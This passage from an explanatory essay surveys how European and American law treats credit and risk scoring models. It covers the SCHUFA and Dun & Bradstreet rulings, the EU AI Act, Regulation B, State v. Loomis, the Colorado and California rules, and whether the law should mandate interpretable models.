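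Separate thresholds for different groups also work with opaque models, so they are not an advantage specific to linear rules. But a published scorecard lets everyone see that the institution treats two people with the same total differently. This may be acceptable for carers or applicants from poorer regions. If the groups are defined by sex or race, it may break the same anti-discrimination laws that critics cited against the Austrian deduction.

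## What the law requires

Most laws on scoring, including those against treating women and men differently, apply equally to a scorecard and a boosted model. None of the main European or American rules requires a linear model, though a few favour simple models indirectly, either by exempting them or because banks are expected to justify using complex ones. Most of the rules require an institution to tell people something about how it reached a decision, but they differ in how much it has to disclose, when, and whether it can keep its weights secret.

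### How a score became a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that an institution makes solely by automated means and that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. If a score is decisive for a contract, the person can have a human review the decision, give their own view and contest it (vzbv, 2026). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

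Both rights depend on how much of the decision a machine made. The Austrian employment service won its court case because its advisers could override the score. A credit bureau can try a similar defence, since it calculates a score and leaves the decision to the bank.

SCHUFA used this defence against a German woman whom a bank had refused a loan. According to IHK Saarland, she had asked how SCHUFA calculated her score, and it sent several replies, which the data protection authority in Hesse considered sufficient. She complained to the authority in October 2018 and went to court in July 2020, PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports.

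The case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as C-634/21. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. It reasoned that otherwise the bank would have to explain a calculation it did not know, while SCHUFA, which knew it, would not have to explain anything. About five years after the woman sued, a court in Wiesbaden then ruled that SCHUFA had to explain why the score had counted against her.

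SCHUFA's old scores were probably linear, but that did not help the woman while the weights were secret.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's finances as too weak. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that the agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

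This suggestion helps users of opaque models because it resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which a bank can produce by rerunning its model. But the explanation has to describe the procedure the agency actually applied. A letter based on a LIME approximation may describe something the model did not do, so using one to comply would be risky.

Publishing a linear rule does not guarantee compliance either. The loan formula that raises 42 features to different powers would probably fail the test, even though every number in it is visible. A letter to the bursary applicant would be much more likely to pass if it showed how the three lines add up to 39 points and that one fewer failed course would have made the total 43.

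The Court of Justice also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that objects to revealing protected information must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. By contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under an older version of German law, that protecting the formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups outweighed the interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025). In 2025, German regional courts still disagreed about whether people could demand the weights.

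Even a favourable ruling may come years too late to help with a phone contract. In another Austrian dispute, a man asked a company for his data in April 2021, and in 2026 the country's highest administrative court overturned the latest decision in the case (gesetzefinden.at, 2026).

### The German ruling of October 2026

After the first of these European rulings, German courts disagreed about when a score counts as decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes two rulings in favour of consumers. The Leipzig Regional Court thought an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough, and in May 2024 it prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and passing on scores. Another court awarded €3,000 to someone who had documented several loan refusals, observing that in mass-market business a bad score almost always leads to a refusal.

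In January 2026, the appeal court in Bamberg took a much narrower view, holding that producing or passing on a score is not enough for a claim under Article 22 (OLG Bamberg, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026). The court required the automated decision to take effect directly, without a third party exercising its own judgement in between.

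The Federal Court of Justice took a position between these two on 21 October 2026. It had four cases before it after a fifth settled. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent the claimants their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the tables it sent also included rating levels, the estimated probability of payment, and the types of data used, with the default risk for each. The claimants still could not follow the method and wanted more information.

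The regional courts rejected their claims, but the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more information. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the Dresden rulings because that court had not properly checked whether the claimants had been subject to an automated decision with serious consequences, according to Bergmann (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*. The court's press release sets out conditions that amount to the following:

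1. SCHUFA passed a score to a company.
2. The company then made a decision with serious consequences for the person, such as refusing a contract.
3. The score was decisive for that decision.

The person has to prove all three, but if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA passed on the score, the court presumes the third, that the score was decisive. mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) points out that outsiders could hardly prove how much weight a company gave the score.

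Suppose the invented consumer with 706 points applies for a phone contract, and the company requests the score and then refuses the contract. To make the claim, the consumer needs only the record of the request and the refusal. Someone who just sees a low score in their own account has no such claim yet, because nobody has refused them anything.

News outlets disagreed about who had won. According to Bergmann's headline, the court had strengthened the right to information, while Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reported a decision in favour of the data collectors. Both descriptions are partly right. SCHUFA does not have to provide anything more for now, but the court held that its 2023 letters would not be enough if the conditions are met. The Dresden court must decide whether they are met and how much detail SCHUFA owes.

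The dispute concerns SCHUFA's old scores. With the new scorecard, consumers can already see the weights these claimants sought, even before anyone turns them down. But the ruling will still matter for lenders that use the old scores or special ones such as SCHUFA's mortgage score.

### Rules about the method itself

Some laws regulate the method itself. Blasek explains that in 2025 German data protection law required credit scores to come from a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method, using data relevant to the calculation. Blasek gives logistic regression as an example, but the wording would also allow gradient boosting, which statisticians have studied for decades.

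A planned replacement, section 37a of the same law, would restrict the inputs instead. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, objected in February to a ban without exceptions on using address data. It welcomed the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft would not achieve it. Such a ban would apply to both scorecards and neural networks.

French administrative law comes closer to requiring a readable rule. A public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must, on request, explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters it applied to that person, with their weights where appropriate. A linear rule can supply these weights exactly because each input has one fixed weight, whereas a boosted model has no single weight for an input such as a missed payment.

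In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that public bodies may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation. Officials must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked. The ruling bars agencies from relying solely on a system that keeps relearning unsupervised, but not necessarily on a complex model that they fit once and leave unchanged. The disclosure rules also have exceptions, and the family benefits agency still kept its current formula secret.

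For loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, partly closes the gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. It lets borrowers ask for human intervention and a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. The directive still lets lenders choose their model.

### The AI Act and its new dates

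The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for admitting people to education, choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. They also include some systems used by police and courts, such as those that assess the risk that someone will reoffend.

Three articles are closest to the argument for readable rules:

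| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A system transparent enough for its user to interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions on its accuracy and limits | The bank or agency using the system |
| 14 | Human overseers who can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it | The overseers and, through them, applicants |
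| 86 | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected |

Article 13 requires a user to be able to interpret the output, which is less demanding than being able to follow the model. A lender could try to meet it with a boosted model, good documentation and an explanation tool. Article 86 applies only to decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision but need not include the model's weights. None of the three articles mentions linear models.

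The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act in July. National Law Review reports that the date for these high-risk uses moved to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up the national bodies meant to check compliance.

The amended timetable in *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86. The right to an explanation under Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies them has also been postponed. Someone refused a loan today would have difficulty relying on Article 86, and the GDPR offers a safer basis for a claim.

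The amendment also affects audits. Under the original act, developers of high-risk systems could, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the institutions that use the systems. A bank could then check more directly whether its model treats minorities worse. It would need to do the same check for a scorecard.

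The EU AI Act may not cover a simple scorecard at all. It defines an AI system as one that *infers* how to produce its output, and it excludes rules written entirely by people, so an equal-weights rule of the kind Dawes recommended would probably fall outside it. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression as basic data processing, but it is unclear whether this exclusion covers a fitted credit score.

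If the EU AI Act exempts simple scorecards, it gives lenders a reason to use them to avoid the cost of compliance. Applicants would gain a rule they could potentially read but lose the act's right to an explanation. They would be worse off if the lender kept the weights secret, as SCHUFA did for years. The GDPR does not exempt simple formulas, so it would still protect applicants.

### Refusal letters in American lending

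For decades, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to cite internal policies or to tell applicants they did not reach the required score.

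The official commentary on Regulation B seems to be written for scorecards. To find which features counted against an applicant, a lender can compare each one with the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. In the bursary example, one of these comparisons made the failed course the main reason, and the other made it attendance. Lenders may use either comparison, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. They do not have to explain how or why a feature counted against someone.

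In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is close to the second step of Rudin's argument. But Rudin would reject a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well, whereas the bureau would allow it if the lender can verify the reasons.

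A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague. The lender would have to give more detail about the purchases that counted against the customer.

Both circulars interpreted the law without adding to it. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders cannot assume that its older interpretations still guide enforcement. But Regulation B itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, whether or not a particular circular remains in effect.

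The European and American standards can lead to different letters. The table applies the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Regulation B to four ways a lender could explain a refusal:

| What the letter contains | Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach the required score" | Not enough | Not enough |
| The full code of a boosted model | Not enough | Not enough |
| "Main reasons: two missed payments and a new account" | Doubtful, because it does not explain how the data led to the result | Enough, if these really were the main reasons |
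| "With one missed payment fewer, we would have accepted you" | Possibly enough | Doubtful, if other features counted more |

A scorecard makes the last two letters easy to write and lets the applicant check them. With an opaque model, the lender can still write both, but the applicant has to trust that they are accurate. The third letter is also harder to get right with such a model, because SHAP's top reasons can change from one run to the next.

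### A secret score in a sentencing hearing

Rules that require lenders to give reasons do not help a criminal defendant. Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its developer kept the weights secret.

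In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into his COMPAS score. But it held that a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the score may not be the determining factor in the sentence. Reports containing the score must carry a warning that the developer does not disclose the weights and that some studies have raised doubts about whether COMPAS treats minorities fairly. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

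As Glenn Rodríguez found, checking the answers is less useful than the court assumed if nobody can tell how much a wrong answer matters. Warning the judge that nobody in the courtroom can see the weights does not help with this. One of the Wisconsin judges wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

Federal judges were more sympathetic in the Idaho and Houston cases, where people had no real way to check the secret scores that set their care budgets or put their jobs at risk. Those scores had more influence on the decisions than a judge may give COMPAS. Both came from regression-type models, so the judges were not objecting to complexity alone. Publishing a short COMPAS scorecard would have answered much of Loomis's complaint, but no court has required developers to build one.

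### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes a shift from impact assessments to explanations after a refusal, the correction of errors and human review.

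The new law covers technology that computes scores, rankings or recommendations about people, if these materially influence a decision about matters such as loans, jobs, education, housing or public benefits. An output meets this test if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so having an employee sign off does not by itself exempt an institution.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an institution that refuses someone to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The institution must also explain how to find out which system and what kinds of data it used. The person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review, though only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to override the decision and must know the principal factors behind the output.

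Under these rules, a refused student could get a wrongly recorded failed course corrected but could not demand the weights. The law lets the institution withhold trade secrets as long as it says that it is withholding something. The right to correction does not cover the score itself, so the student could not use it to object that 4 points is too much for one failed course. An institution can meet these duties about as easily with an opaque model as with a linear one. Colorado's attorney general must adopt more detailed rules by the start of 2027.

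Like the AI Act, the Colorado law exempts some simple tools. It does not cover calculators, or spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. Idaho used a spreadsheet to set care budgets. In Colorado, the exemption for a similar tool would depend partly on whether staff analyse the result or simply apply it. It may also depend on whether regression counts as machine learning, a term the law does not define. A tool that uses Dawes's equal weights would be more likely to be exempt than one that uses weights fitted by software.

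In *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, the campaign group EPIC criticises the exemptions, saying they cover many of the organisations most likely to use such systems. Individuals cannot sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. Lenders need not send a second refusal notice if their federal one contains everything Colorado requires.

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. They have to tell people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and, on request, explain the system's logic and its role in the decision. Baker McKenzie's *Colorado legislature approves comprehensive rewrite of state AI law* describes Colorado's and California's definitions of the technology as substantially similar. But California's definition is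 probably narrower, because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California's rules also exclude public agencies and much of the data that banks hold under federal privacy law.

Neither state requires a business to use an interpretable model.

### Bank supervisors and complexity

Financial supervisors come closest to asking whether a complex model is worth it. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how many borrowers will default, which determines how much capital they need to absorb losses. Banks need permission to do this, and their internal ratings must also play an essential part in deciding who gets a loan. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a guide explaining what it expects of these models.

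The ECB added a section on machine learning when it revised the guide in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain such models adequately and to show that the models' performance justifies their complexity. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates supervision across the EU, had earlier advised banks to avoid overly complex methods if simpler ones give similar results, and not to add many features that predict little.

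The ECB makes banks justify complex models by their performance gains, at least for calculating capital. It sets no minimum gain in AUC, and its guide only describes how it interprets existing law. A bank can still use a black box if it makes a good enough case.

In credit tests by Baesens and colleagues, CatBoost outperformed logistic regression, which could justify some added complexity. The lead disappeared when defaults were very rare, so a bank with very few defaults could hardly use it to argue for boosting.

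TabPFN-3 kept its lead but underestimated the default rate. A bank that expects too few defaults sets aside too little capital, so a bank using TabPFN-3 would have to show that it had corrected the error, and also explain the network. A small gain in ranking may not be worth the work.

Like Rudin's proposal, the ECB's approach requires whoever wants a complex model to defend it. But supervisors want to prevent banks from failing, and the explanations are mainly for the bank's staff and its inspectors. A bank could therefore satisfy the ECB and still send refused applicants a letter they cannot check.

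### Should the law require interpretable models?

Some have called for broader restrictions than Rudin's limited ban on black boxes. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, recommended that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using black boxes. A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can produce a full explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of some neural networks.

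One argument for such a rule is that duties to give reasons are hard to enforce. To check a lender's refusal letters, a regulator needs access to the model and a reliable way to find the true reasons. With a published scorecard, any applicant can check the letter. Most refused applicants will never complain, so a protection that works without a complaint could help many more of them.

Opponents of a legal mandate mostly point to the loss of accuracy. Alex John London's objection to demanding explanations in medicine is stronger against a legal mandate, which would bind even institutions that lose a lot by switching. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, argued in 2018 that regulators should hold organisations responsible for harmful results instead of requiring them to explain their algorithms. Blattner and colleagues' results on audited credit models give this position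 some support.

Businesses also object to the cost of compliance. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's first law would drive companies out of the state. This warning is hard to test because the law never took effect. The law did not require interpretable models, and one that did would probably meet more resistance.

Lawmakers would also have to define what they are requiring. A law that required only that models be linear would permit a formula with 300 features, or one that adds a language model's rating of a CV to years of experience, but would prohibit a short decision tree that people can follow easily. Requiring the model with the fewest features would not work either, because a short scorecard can leave people with fewer ways to change the result.

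A legislator could instead require that people be able to recalculate their own score from records they can check, without restricting the form of the model. This rule would permit SCHUFA's table, a short decision tree and the bursary formula. It would rule out COMPAS as long as its weights are secret, even if the formula is linear. It would also rule out most boosted models, so lawmakers would have to decide whether some uses, such as ranking a whole country's university applicants, deserve an exception.
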